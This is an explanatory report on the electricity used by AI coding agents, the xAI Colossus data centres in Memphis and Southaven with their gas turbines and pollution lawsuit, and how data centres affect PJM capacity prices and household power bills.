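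Logs record tokens but not electricity, so an agent's electricity use has to be estimated. The largest unknown in every estimate is the energy needed to reread the cache. For a typical request with about 800 new tokens, 153,000 cached tokens and 389 output tokens, Vartziotis and colleagues give a central estimate of 11.5 Wh. The figure would be 0.66 Wh if rereading the cache used no energy, and 30.1 Wh if the accelerators had to process all the cached text from the beginning.

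### Three programmers' logs

Three sets of logs from 2026 allow a comparison. Simon Couch made an early attempt in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), scaling up Epoch AI's estimate for a chat answer by working out the energy used per token of each type. According to Bahi's summary, he used 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, 390 Wh per million new input tokens and 39 Wh per million cached tokens.

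In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own use of AI agents. He typed 1,138 prompts, which set off more than 14,000 calls to the model. He converted the tokens into energy by three published methods. For his central estimate, he assumed that cached text takes 10% as much energy as new text, the same ratio as in Anthropic's prices. He estimated that the eight weeks took about 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. That is about 150 Wh per prompt and 3 kWh per day, and his heaviest day took 11 kWh.

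| Log | Tokens | Estimated electricity | Energy per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, median session | 592,000 | 41 Wh | 69 Wh |
| The Climate Brink, eight weeks | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh | 53 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, ten weeks | 0.99 billion | 248 kWh | 250 Wh |
| The same ten weeks, by the EcoLogits calculator | 0.99 billion | 10 kWh | 10 Wh |

Couch puts the energy of a median session at 41 Wh and Hausfather at roughly 600 Wh, about fifteen times as much, mostly because Hausfather's sessions were much longer. Their per-token estimates nearly agree, but the agreement is not independent confirmation, because one of Hausfather's methods used Couch's factors.

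The estimates in the last two rows differ 25-fold for identical work. EcoLogits, a widely used open-source calculator, calculates GPU energy from the tokens a model writes and ignores those it reads, so it misses most of what an agent does. The estimate by Vartziotis and colleagues is probably too high. About 90% of it is energy for reading cached text, which they calculated with a formula from their earlier paper, *From Tokens to Watt-hours*. They had checked that formula only on requests of 500 tokens in and 500 out, more than a hundred times shorter than the requests here. For the new study they tested three open models and found that the time per token rose steadily with the length of the conversation, which supports the form of the calculation but not the size of the result. They place their result at or near the high end of what is plausible.

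Hausfather's estimate lies between the two, and roughly 50 to 150 Wh per prompt is a reasonable estimate for heavy use of a leading model. That range could still be several times too high or too low. All three programmers used Anthropic's models, and Anthropic publishes no energy figures that would settle the question.

Even the token counts are easy to get wrong. Claude Code writes several log lines for one reply and repeats the full count on each, so a simple sum comes out about 2.2 times too high. Hausfather had Claude write the analysis, and it also made a doubling error, which he caught only because the total looked too large. Vartziotis and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction. When the main agent hands part of a job to another copy of the model, the log records only the copy's last call, which understates those tokens tenfold. Correcting this raised their estimate of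 total energy by only about 5%, since the copies did little of the work and mostly ran on a smaller model.

### Metered agents, and what the energy buys

A few researchers have measured the energy agents use, though on smaller systems. *AgentStop* (2026) ran a programming agent on a consumer device, using an open model with 30 billion parameters. The agent had to repair real faults in published software, taken from the SWE-bench Verified test set. A task could take 8 to 10 minutes and 50 to 60 calls to the model, and a failed attempt used about 3 Wh, or 3% of a large laptop battery. The agent solved 18.8% of the tasks. If successful attempts used as much energy as failed ones, the agent used about 16 Wh for each task it solved, including the energy spent on failures.

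This is a fraction of Hausfather's 150 Wh per prompt, but the small agent failed four times out of five on tasks that larger models often solve. Energy per finished task is the fairer measure, and by that measure a bigger system is not always worse or better. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) compared three models on 45 such repairs:

| Model | Repairs solved | Assumed electricity per 1,000 output tokens |
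|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 0.48 Wh |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 6.68 Wh |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 82.2% | 2.43 Wh |

The model with the highest assumed energy per token did not solve the most tasks. But the electricity figures are estimates, and the table does not show how many tokens each model needed.

Adding more agents to a job is a less promising use of energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) measured whole systems on several kinds of programming work and found that energy use generally rose as the arrangement of agents became more complex, while results rarely improved to match. Among the exceptions, a single agent writing code on one workstation used slightly less energy than the model alone.

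Programmers can also save energy by organising their work differently. Vartziotis and colleagues calculate that starting a new conversation for each task would have cut the engineer's estimated energy use by about 60%. That is an upper limit, because an agent without the earlier conversation may need extra calls to recover information. On the same logs, Opus, the largest Anthropic model in the comparison, would have used about ten times as much energy as Haiku, the smallest, if Haiku could do the work in the same number of steps.

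### A day's use beside a kettle and a laptop

Heating a litre of water from 15 °C to boiling takes 99 Wh, or about 110 Wh including an electric kettle's losses. Hausfather says his laptop draws about 50 W. The first three rows of the table use Bahi's central values of 0.34 Wh for a short answer, 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer and 150 Wh for one task given to an agent.

| One day's use | Electricity | Water a kettle could boil | Laptop time |
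|---|---|---|---|
| Five short answers | 1.7 Wh | 15 ml, a tablespoon | 2 minutes |
| Twenty short answers and three with reasoning | 21 Wh | 0.2 litres, a small cup | 25 minutes |
| Twenty short answers and ten agent tasks | 1,510 Wh | 14 litres | 30 hours |
| Hausfather's average day with agents | 3,000 Wh | 27 litres | 60 hours |

A light chat user's laptop uses far more electricity than the data centre does to answer their questions. An hour spent reading the five answers would take 50 Wh, about 30 times as much as producing them. The programmer's laptop uses 400 Wh in eight hours, about a quarter of what the ten agent tasks used in the data centre.

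The programmer's row is the less certain of the two kinds. Bahi gives it a range of 600 to 2,900 Wh. Its value of 150 Wh per task comes only from Hausfather's logs, so the last two rows are not independent evidence. Ritchie used a different method to estimate 2,400 Wh for a hypothetical heavy user, assuming 24 agent tasks a day at 100 Wh each. That per-task figure is twice the IEA's GPU-only value.

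Couch's own use came to about 1,300 Wh a day, according to Hunner (2026). Willison (2026) reports that those tokens cost $15 to $20 a day, so a programmer who pays by the token already has a reason to avoid waste. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about 10 cents, less than 1% of that price.

### What chat cannot explain

The IEA calculated that 10 billion chatbot queries a day, about the number of internet searches worldwide, would use about 3.7 TWh a year at a generous 1 Wh each. Ritchie notes that this is about 2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

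Training, images and video account for part of the rest. Ritchie thinks the largest part may be AI that people use without asking for it, in search results, advertising, social media feeds and office software. Companies do not publish how they divide their computing among these uses, so outsiders cannot check this.

Agents could come to use a large share of data centres' electricity. Bahi's rule for scaling up is that if a billion people each use 24 Wh a day, the data centres draw an average of 1 GW. Five short answers per person per day would need 0.07 GW. Ten agent tasks and twenty short answers per person per day would need 63 GW, more than the 55 GW that all the world's data centres averaged in 2025. Few people work that way now. Better chips and models should cut the energy of each task, although cheaper answers may lead people to ask for more.

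## The Colossus data centre in Memphis

Outsiders have watched few data centres as closely as Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which xAI built to train its Grok models. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 and now calls the business SpaceXAI. Colossus consists of two data centres, Colossus 1 and the larger Colossus 2. The main power plant for Colossus 2 burns gas just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

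### From an empty factory to a gigawatt

Work on Colossus 1 began on 24 April 2024, when builders added a road beside a former Electrolux factory, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline based on satellite images, company statements and regulators' files. By 2 September the building held 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. The table combines that timeline with the one in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Its power figures cover only the computers, not cooling or other overhead.

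| When | Site | Accelerators in place | Power of the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100 | 139 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 150,000 H100 and 50,000 H200 | 278 MW |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 30,000 GB200 added | 340 MW |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB200 | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB300 added | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | at least 220,000 GB300 added | 946 MW |
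| Early 2027 (forecast) | Colossus 2 | not announced | 1,531 MW |

Epoch AI estimates a site's power partly by counting its cooling machines, which are visible from above. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power the chips inside can draw. In June 2026 the cooling at Colossus 2 could support about 850 MW of computers and the power equipment about 900 MW, so the published figure of 946 MW may be slightly too high for that date. Epoch AI's ranking of AI data centres lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, presumably a later estimate. That makes it the largest known, ahead of the 1,037 MW site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

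SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives 122 days for bringing the first cluster of Colossus 1 online and 91 days for the first cluster of Colossus 2, compared with about two years for a 100 MW data centre on an empty site. The comparison is not quite fair, because xAI started with an existing building both times. At Colossus 2, workers were clearing land in February 2025 and the first cluster was running by October, so SpaceX must have started its count well after the work began. Even counting from February, the first cluster took seven and a half months, less than a third of the two-year benchmark, for more than twice the power.

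Colossus 2 can do as much arithmetic as 1.1 million H100 chips, enough to repeat Grok 4's final training run in about nine days at the same efficiency. In May 2026 xAI was training Grok 5 there, according to the prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). xAI also rents out chips. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 that month and now shares Colossus 2 with xAI and Cursor, which makes a programming tool.

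### Cooling a 130 kW rack

Colossus 2 fits so much power into its buildings because each rack draws far more power than racks did a few years ago. The IEA compares three generations of NVIDIA hardware. In 2020 a rack held 32 chips of about 400 W each and drew around 13 kW. A rack of the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, holds 72 chips and draws 130 kW. Racks of the Rubin generation should reach 600 kW, and NVIDIA is working towards 1 MW racks.

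The 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 would fill about 6,100 Blackwell racks. At 130 kW each, those racks would draw 794 MW, close to the 830 MW or more that SpaceX's figures imply. A rack covers less than a square metre, so all 6,100 would fit on a football pitch if there were no aisles between them. At the power density of racks in 2020, the same load would have needed about 64,000 racks.

Engineers pack the chips together because the chips in a rack work as one computer, and short connections between them are faster and waste less energy. But this also concentrates the heat in one place. The table shows how much air or water would have to pass through one rack each second to carry the heat away, assuming the coolant warms by 15 °C and the front of the rack measures 1.3 square metres.

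| Rack | Power | Air per second | Speed of the air | Water per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 kW | 0.7 m³ | 0.6 m/s | 0.2 litres |
| Blackwell | 130 kW | 7 m³ | 5.6 m/s | 2 litres |
| Rubin, as announced | 600 kW | 33 m³ | 26 m/s | 10 litres |

Fans can easily move enough air to cool the first rack, but the third would need a storm-force wind. Water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so operators of dense racks run liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. This requires pumps, pipes and leak detection throughout the building.

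In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers outside Colossus 2. These large refrigeration machines remove heat from the site and could serve about 200 MW. Builders have since added arrays of fans that cool liquid with outside air. At Colossus 1, xAI had disconnected or removed all the chillers by February 2026 and relied on cooling towers, which get rid of heat by evaporating water. Towers need less electricity than chillers but far more water. Removing all the heat from 340 MW of computers by evaporation would use about 12 million litres of water a day.

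Denser racks also need different wiring. A 600 kW rack supplied at 400 volts would draw 1,500 amps. Doubling the voltage halves the current, and because cable losses rise with the square of the current, a quarter of the copper can then carry the same power with the same losses. The IEA expects the densest sites to move to 800 volts and to direct current, which removes some of the conversion steps between the grid and the chip. The solid-state transformers that would make this compact are not yet available at large scale.

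### Power that jumps within a second

Thousands of chips training one model calculate at the same time, stop to exchange results, and start again, so their demand for electricity rises and falls together. A town's demand stays fairly smooth because its residents switch on their kettles at different times.

The IEA describes a block of AI servers that went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. The type of gas turbine that developers install at data centres takes about five minutes to start, and can then change its output by about half its capacity a minute. A running 30 MW turbine would therefore need more than a minute and a half to match the jump. Unless another source supplied the difference, the voltage would drop for everything on the same circuit. Swings like these can also damage equipment on the site or disturb the grid outside it.

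Operators put several kinds of energy storage between the chips and the grid to smooth changes in demand. Capacitors, which release a small charge almost instantly, cover the first thousandths of a second. Batteries cover the following seconds and minutes, and also keep the site running while a generator starts. Software can help by making idle chips do pointless arithmetic so that demand never falls far, but this wastes electricity. Some grid operators now limit how quickly a large customer's demand may change.

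xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of a shipping container, at Colossus 1 (Tom's Hardware, *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*). By July 2026, a satellite image showed 720 Megapacks at xAI's Memphis hub (Canary Media, *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*). xAI has released few details, but if each unit stores about 3.9 MWh, the usual figure for a large Megapack, together they could run Colossus 2 for about two and a half hours.

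xAI may have learned about the swings the hard way. Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, summarises a CNBC documentary in which the changing load at Colossus 1 was breaking the gas turbines, so that xAI had to turn to the grid and keep the turbines as backup. This is a secondhand account, but it fits what the IEA expects of turbines that have to follow such a load unaided. It cannot have put xAI off on-site power altogether, because the company then built a much larger gas plant for Colossus 2, with batteries.

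### Why xAI generated its own power

The local grid could not supply Colossus as fast as xAI could install chips. xAI installed more than 400 MW of gas turbines at Colossus 1 in 2024 and 2025, and the IEA calls the site the largest data centre so far to use on-site generation as its main source of electricity. A grid connection added in 2025 supplied 150 MW, little more than half of what the computers could draw by then. xAI faced the same problem at Colossus 2 and put the turbines in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests it may have expected faster approval there.

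On-site power usually costs more than grid power. For a 1 GW site with turbines available 85% of the time, the IEA puts the cost at $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour. Large industrial customers in states such as Texas and Louisiana pay as little as $60 for grid power. At those prices, a data centre that drew 1 MW all year would pay $1.1 million to $1.4 million more for on-site power.

The data-centre tracking firm Cleanview estimates that each megawatt can earn $10 million to $12 million in revenue a year, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. Profit is lower, since the chips cost far more than the power. But the chips cost the same whether they run or sit idle without a power connection, so paying triple for electricity makes financial sense if the alternative is waiting a year.

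Buyers of new gas turbines now wait five years or more in some cases, and permits take time as well, so the IEA warns that building a power plant may be no faster than waiting for a grid connection. xAI avoided both delays at first by bringing in portable turbines and starting them without air permits.

### The missing permits

In the United States, a large new source of air pollution generally needs a permit before it is built. The permit limits its emissions and usually requires equipment to clean the exhaust. The public can also comment before the source starts operating, which matters most to people living nearby.

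Owen reports that xAI installed turbines at Colossus 1 before it had permits, on the grounds that the turbines were temporary. It received permits for 15 turbines in July 2025, but ran 35. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of campaigning lawyers, appealed against the permits.

The Southaven plant grew much larger. xAI relied on a decision by Mississippi's regulators that portable equipment could run for up to a year without an air permit. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited regulators' emails for the figure of 59. Later that month the regulators counted 69 temporary turbines, more than double the number xAI had acknowledged. By then the plant could generate about 1,775 MW, which Gaffney compares with the largest power stations in the state.

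Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and fine particles that damage the lungs. They also emit carbon monoxide and some formaldehyde, which causes cancer. For about half of the unpermitted turbines, Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines*, gives yearly estimates of 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides, 4,000 tons of carbon monoxide and 22 tons of formaldehyde. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that the amounts alleged in court are roughly twice as large, at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde. The two sets of figures agree fairly well after adjusting for the number of turbines, but they are estimates of yearly emissions and do not show how much pollution any neighbour breathed.

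The neighbours do not share the benefits and harms equally either. Stanciuc reports that about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black. Taylor Logsdon, of the Colonial Hills neighbourhood in Southaven, told Gaffney that the plant's noise keeps her children awake and that she doubts her family could afford to move. xAI built a $7 million sound wall, but Gaffney found that it did little to muffle the noise. Residents have brought a proposed class action over the noise and the value of their homes (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*).

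### The lawsuit and xAI's reply

The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, arguing that xAI was operating a power plant without the permits required by the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The act lets private citizens sue polluters, and Earthjustice, an environmental law group, calls such suits "an essential backstop" when regulators fail to act (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026).

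xAI's main defence is that the turbines were mobile equipment and therefore did not need the permits. In June the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that shutting down the plant would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official stated under oath that Grok was one of only four privately owned leading models able to support national-security work. The Pentagon was also a customer, with a contract worth up to $200 million. xAI later told an appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting, when it tried to have the case paused.

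In October, Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department take part in the case but rejected its claim that it could end a citizens' suit by itself, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan. That finding removes much of the basis for xAI's defence, but the court has yet to decide whether the company broke the law.

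Mississippi's environmental regulator did not wait for the court to rule before reaching an agreement with xAI, under which the company will remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen (2026), *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). At the end of August the company said it had switched off 11 (Bennett (2026), *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*).

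The agreement will not end gas burning in Southaven. SpaceX expects a dedicated gas plant to be the main source of power for Colossus 2, with more grid power added over time. The company says it pays for the grid expansion and cuts its use when the community needs the power. In November xAI installed eight converted jet engines, this time with permits, but Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* reports concerns about their carbon monoxide emissions.

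The grid could eventually replace much of this generation. In August xAI asked the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, to provide more electricity directly, according to Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power*. On 29 November Musk wrote that workers were connecting Colossus 2 to the TVA's 500,000-volt network to supply almost 1 GW more. The TVA has not confirmed the amount or a date, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

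A win for the NAACP could bring penalties or stricter conditions on the new plant, but it could not undo the pollution the turbines have already emitted. The company has kept most of what it gained by starting early. Other developers could reasonably conclude that waiting for a permit costs more than defending a lawsuit, unless penalties approach the roughly $10 million in revenue that each megawatt can bring in a year.

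### How much spare capacity a site needs

A data centre that generates its own power needs spare turbines, because turbines break down and need maintenance. Suppose a 1 GW site has ten turbines of 100 MW, each available 90% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten are available only 35% of the time. Even with sixteen turbines, the site would be short of power for about four and a half hours a year, while operators typically aim for about five minutes or less.

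The IEA calculates that a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or more, to match the reliability of a grid in a rich country. The extra turbines burn little fuel, but the owner has to pay for them. A site with smaller turbines needs less spare capacity, because each breakdown removes less power. Spare turbines don't help if the site's only gas pipeline fails, so some owners also need stored fuel or diesel generators.

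The Southaven plant fits this range. With 20% added for cooling and other overhead, 946 MW of computers would need about 1,135 MW, and the plant's 1,775 MW is 56% more than that.

### A hundred gigawatts of on-site gas

Colossus is an early example of a data centre powered by its own gas plant, which many developers now want to build. The IEA counts more than 100 GW of gas plants planned worldwide for data centres' own use, all but about 13 GW of it in the United States. These US plants make up more than a third of the new gas-fired capacity planned in the country and about 10% of that planned worldwide.

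Developers may never build most of this capacity. The IEA used satellite images to track 63 of these plants, with a combined capacity of 50 GW. In February 2026, 75% of that capacity showed no sign of construction, 10% was in site preparation and 11% had visible buildings. About 5% was complete, the same share as a year earlier.

If developers did build all of it, the 87 GW of American plants would add roughly 13% to the US power sector's carbon dioxide emissions. Assuming that a third of the capacity is spare and that data centres use 70% of the rest on average, the plants would generate about 360 TWh a year. A turbine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity emits about half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so the plants would emit about 180 million tonnes a year, compared with the roughly 1.4 billion tonnes the sector emits now.

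By the same method, Colossus 2 would emit about 3.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if it ran entirely on gas at 75% of its June 2026 capacity. That is about 25 times Epoch AI's estimate of the emissions from training Grok 4. Permits and exhaust filters would cut the nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde that reach Colonial Hills but would barely reduce the carbon dioxide, which depends on how much gas the plant burns.

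Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX now aims to add about 13 GW in 2027. They think this is possible and have identified sites for more than 9 GW, of which 3.6 GW was under construction in November. If SpaceX powered all 13 GW as it first powered Colossus 2, with the spare capacity the IEA allows for breakdowns, it would need 17 to 22 GW of turbines. That is about a third of what the leading manufacturers can make in a year.

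## Northern Virginia and the price of electricity

Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data centre, but Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). Many of them are in Data Center Alley, an area of Loudoun County, outside Washington. They take nearly all their power from the public grid, so they can affect the electricity bills of people hundreds of miles away.

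Commercial customers, including data centres, buy 59% of the electricity sold in Virginia. EPRI estimated that data centres used about a quarter of the state's electricity in 2023, a larger share than in any other state.

The cluster began in the 1990s around one of the internet's first big exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other. Companies that wanted fast connections put their servers nearby, and telecoms firms laid more fibre to reach them. Land and power were fairly cheap, and Virginia later exempted much data-centre equipment from sales tax. Cloud companies also like to keep several sites within a few dozen miles of each other, so that each can hold an up-to-date copy of the others' data.

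Virginia is part of a grid that PJM Interconnection operates for 67 million people in 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. About 40% of American data centres are in PJM's area, according to its *Large Load Adjustment Requests Summary* (2025). PJM expects peak summer demand to rise from 156 GW in 2026 to 222 GW in 2036. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, attributes the growth largely to data centres.

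### Paying power plants to be available

Power plants in PJM earn money for the electricity they generate and for capacity, a promise to be available when the grid needs them. Without capacity payments, a plant that runs only on the hottest afternoons might earn too little to stay open. PJM buys most of its capacity at auction.

1. PJM forecasts peak demand for a year that starts in June. It adds a reserve large enough that a shortage should force blackouts only about once in ten years.
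2. Owners offer their plants at a price. PJM counts each plant at the output it can rely on when the grid is under most strain, so a solar farm counts for far less than its maximum.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and every seller it accepts receives the same price, roughly that of the last offer needed.
4. The companies that supply homes and businesses pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

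The price, in dollars per megawatt-day, is the payment for keeping one megawatt available for one day. At the latest price of $325, a plant that counts as 100 MW earns $11.9 million a year, plus what it earns for any electricity it generates.

Because every seller receives the same price, a small rise in forecast demand can raise the total cost a great deal. Suppose a grid needs 100 GW, and plants totalling exactly that offer to be available for $50 or less per megawatt per day. Capacity then costs $5 million a day. The next few gigawatts would come from old plants that need expensive repairs, and their owners want $250. If new data centres raise the forecast by 3 GW, every plant receives $250 and the daily cost rises to $25.75 million, about five times as much for 3% more demand. The data centres pay about 3% of the new total, and other customers pay the rest. The cost rises even if the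 data centres are never built, because the price depends on the forecast.

### From $29 to $325

The price in most of PJM was $28.92 for the year that began in June 2024 and $269.92 for the following year. It has stayed above $269.92 since. The prices and totals in the table come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column gives estimates by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, of what each auction would have cost without data centres.

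| Year starting in June | Price per MW-day | Total | Due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

Across the four expensive auctions, data centres account for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in capacity costs, or 46%, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Their share has fallen partly because a price cap has applied since the auction for 2026. The cap limits how far new demand can push up the price, so removing data centres from the calculation lowers the total by less.

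Without the price cap, the latest auction, in July 2026, would have cleared at $554.72 in most of PJM and $776.69 in northern Illinois. The total cost would have been $13.3 billion higher, at $29.7 billion, but PJM would have obtained only 77 MW more capacity, because nearly every plant that could offer had already done so. PJM cautions that owners might have made different offers without a cap, and a higher price might have encouraged more construction in later years.

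PJM accepted nearly every offer but still fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. Its reserve for the year is 14.7% of peak demand, against a target of 20%. PJM (2026) notes that it will have less margin when plants fail or the weather is extreme, but that blackouts are not certain.

High prices have so far mostly increased the income of existing power plants, though they should attract new ones. Only 525 MW of the 138,318 MW that PJM bought in July came from new plants or upgrades. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permits, scarce equipment and the auction, which guarantees a price for only one year while a power plant takes decades to pay off. PJM reached much the same conclusion about its market in May.

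### Data centres or bad rules

In a June 2025 report quoted by the American Public Power Association, Monitoring Analytics called the tight market "almost entirely the result of large load additions from data centers". By August 2026 it was also saying that data centres did not cause all of the increase in capacity costs.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, argue that PJM's auction design was the main reason its customers' bills rose by about 20%. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on data centres and the power market, and only subscribers can read the full method.

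Their explanation has some independent support. The IEA also lists long delays in connecting new plants to PJM's grid and a change in how PJM rates plants, which reduced the credit some gas plants receive. Monitoring Analytics itself criticised PJM for introducing its new auction design before testing it fully.

The two explanations are compatible. In the auction for 2024, 8,530 MW of the capacity on offer went unsold, compared with 1,020 MW in the next auction. When so little is left over, either a few gigawatts less demand or a few gigawatts more credit for existing plants could bring the price down sharply. Each side can therefore show that its own factor cost billions, and the two estimates can't simply be added together. Data centres differ from the rule changes in that their demand is still growing.

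### What reaches a household bill

Wholesale electricity in PJM cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, 46.5% more than a year earlier, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). The monitor attributes $10.48 of that price to the effect of data centres on capacity costs. That would add about $9.40 a month to the bill of a household using 900 kWh a month if its supplier passed the cost on evenly, but the actual charge depends on how much power the supplier needs at peak times.

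Data centres' effect on capacity costs explains at most 28% of the year's increase of $36.96. Nearly two-thirds of the increase came from the price of energy. Gas became more expensive, and PJM repeatedly applied the penalty price it uses when a power line is at its limit. Most of the penalties on the highest-capacity lines came during a severe winter storm in January, when wholesale power averaged $191. The monitor thinks PJM applied the penalty wrongly in most cases. Lines in Data Center Alley also went over their limits for several hours on 26 May, so data centres may explain a small part of the higher energy costs too.

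How much of this a family pays depends on the state. New Jersey's suppliers buy capacity through PJM's market and pass the cost to customers, and average bills there rose by roughly 17% to 20% in 2025. PJM's July 2025 auction did not cause that increase, because it set prices for the year from June 2026. PJM had expected it to add only 1.5% to 5% to bills (S&P Global, 2025). Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, owns many power plants, and their capacity revenue offsets much of what its customers pay for capacity. A New Jersey home may therefore pay more through the auction for Virginia's data centres than a Virginia home does, although Dominion's customers also help pay for the new lines and plants it builds.

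### When new demand lowers the price

Adding a large customer can also make electricity cheaper. The IEA estimates that plants and wires account for 40% to 60% of the cost of a power system. These costs barely change with the amount of electricity people use, so selling more electricity spreads them over more units.

Suppose a small utility has fixed costs of $60 million a year and spends $50 on fuel for each megawatt-hour. It sells a million megawatt-hours a year, so its average price has to be $110 per megawatt-hour, with $60 covering fixed costs and $50 covering fuel. A data centre then asks for another 250,000 megawatt-hours a year, an average of about 29 MW.

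| | Fixed costs | Megawatt-hours sold | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $60 million | 1,000,000 | $110 |
| Existing plants and lines can supply it | $60 million | 1,250,000 | $98 |
| The utility needs new plants and lines | $90 million | 1,250,000 | $122 |
| The utility builds them, but the data centre never opens | $90 million | 1,000,000 | $140 |

Everyone's price falls by 11% if the utility has spare capacity and rises by 11% if it has to spend an extra $30 million a year. The price stays the same if the extra spending is $15 million a year, because the new equipment then costs $60 for each new megawatt-hour, as the old equipment did before. If the utility commits to the $30 million and the data centre never opens, the remaining customers pay 27% more for the same electricity.

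The IEA compared electricity prices with demand across several countries and US states between 2019 and 2024 and found only a weak relationship. American states where demand grew faster generally did not have larger price increases. The IEA cites an earlier study by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, that found the same. This is good evidence that growth in demand doesn't automatically raise prices. However, the comparison does not adjust for fuel prices, taxes or regulation, and a state's average can hide increases near a cluster of data centres. It also ends in 2024, before the first of PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025, so it mostly covers a period when American grids had spare capacity.

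In a study that Arshad describes, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimate that data centres raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern part of California's Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so a 17% rise would add about 5% to 8% if suppliers passed it on in full. Across the four grids in the study, data centres paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused, or 38%.

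New demand is therefore likely to lower bills where the grid has spare capacity at its busiest hour and the customer uses most of what it reserves. Data centres only partly meet the second condition. Their average demand is 75% to 90% of their peak, which spreads fixed costs well, but they often reserve much more capacity than they use. The risk of higher bills is greater in PJM, where new demand raises auction payments to existing plants, so customers can pay more even before anyone builds anything.

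Data centres could avoid much of the problem by using less power at the busiest times. The IEA calculates that existing grids would have room for all the new data centres it expects by 2035 if they could cut their demand for 0.1% to 1% of the year, or 9 to 88 hours. They could run on batteries, reduce cooling for a while or postpone work that isn't urgent. But a company that rents out data-centre space often cannot control its tenants' computers, and contracts may penalise any interruption.

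The financial incentive is also weak. Capacity for one megawatt costs about $119,000 a year at the latest price, roughly 1% of the $10 million or more in revenue that Cleanview estimates each megawatt can earn. Data centre demand is driving up the price, which strains household budgets but hardly matters to data centre operators.

### Requests for power that nobody may use

Developers often ask several utilities for power while they choose a site, so the same data centre can appear in more than one forecast. The Altoona Mirror's *Power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) calls these duplicates "ghost projects".

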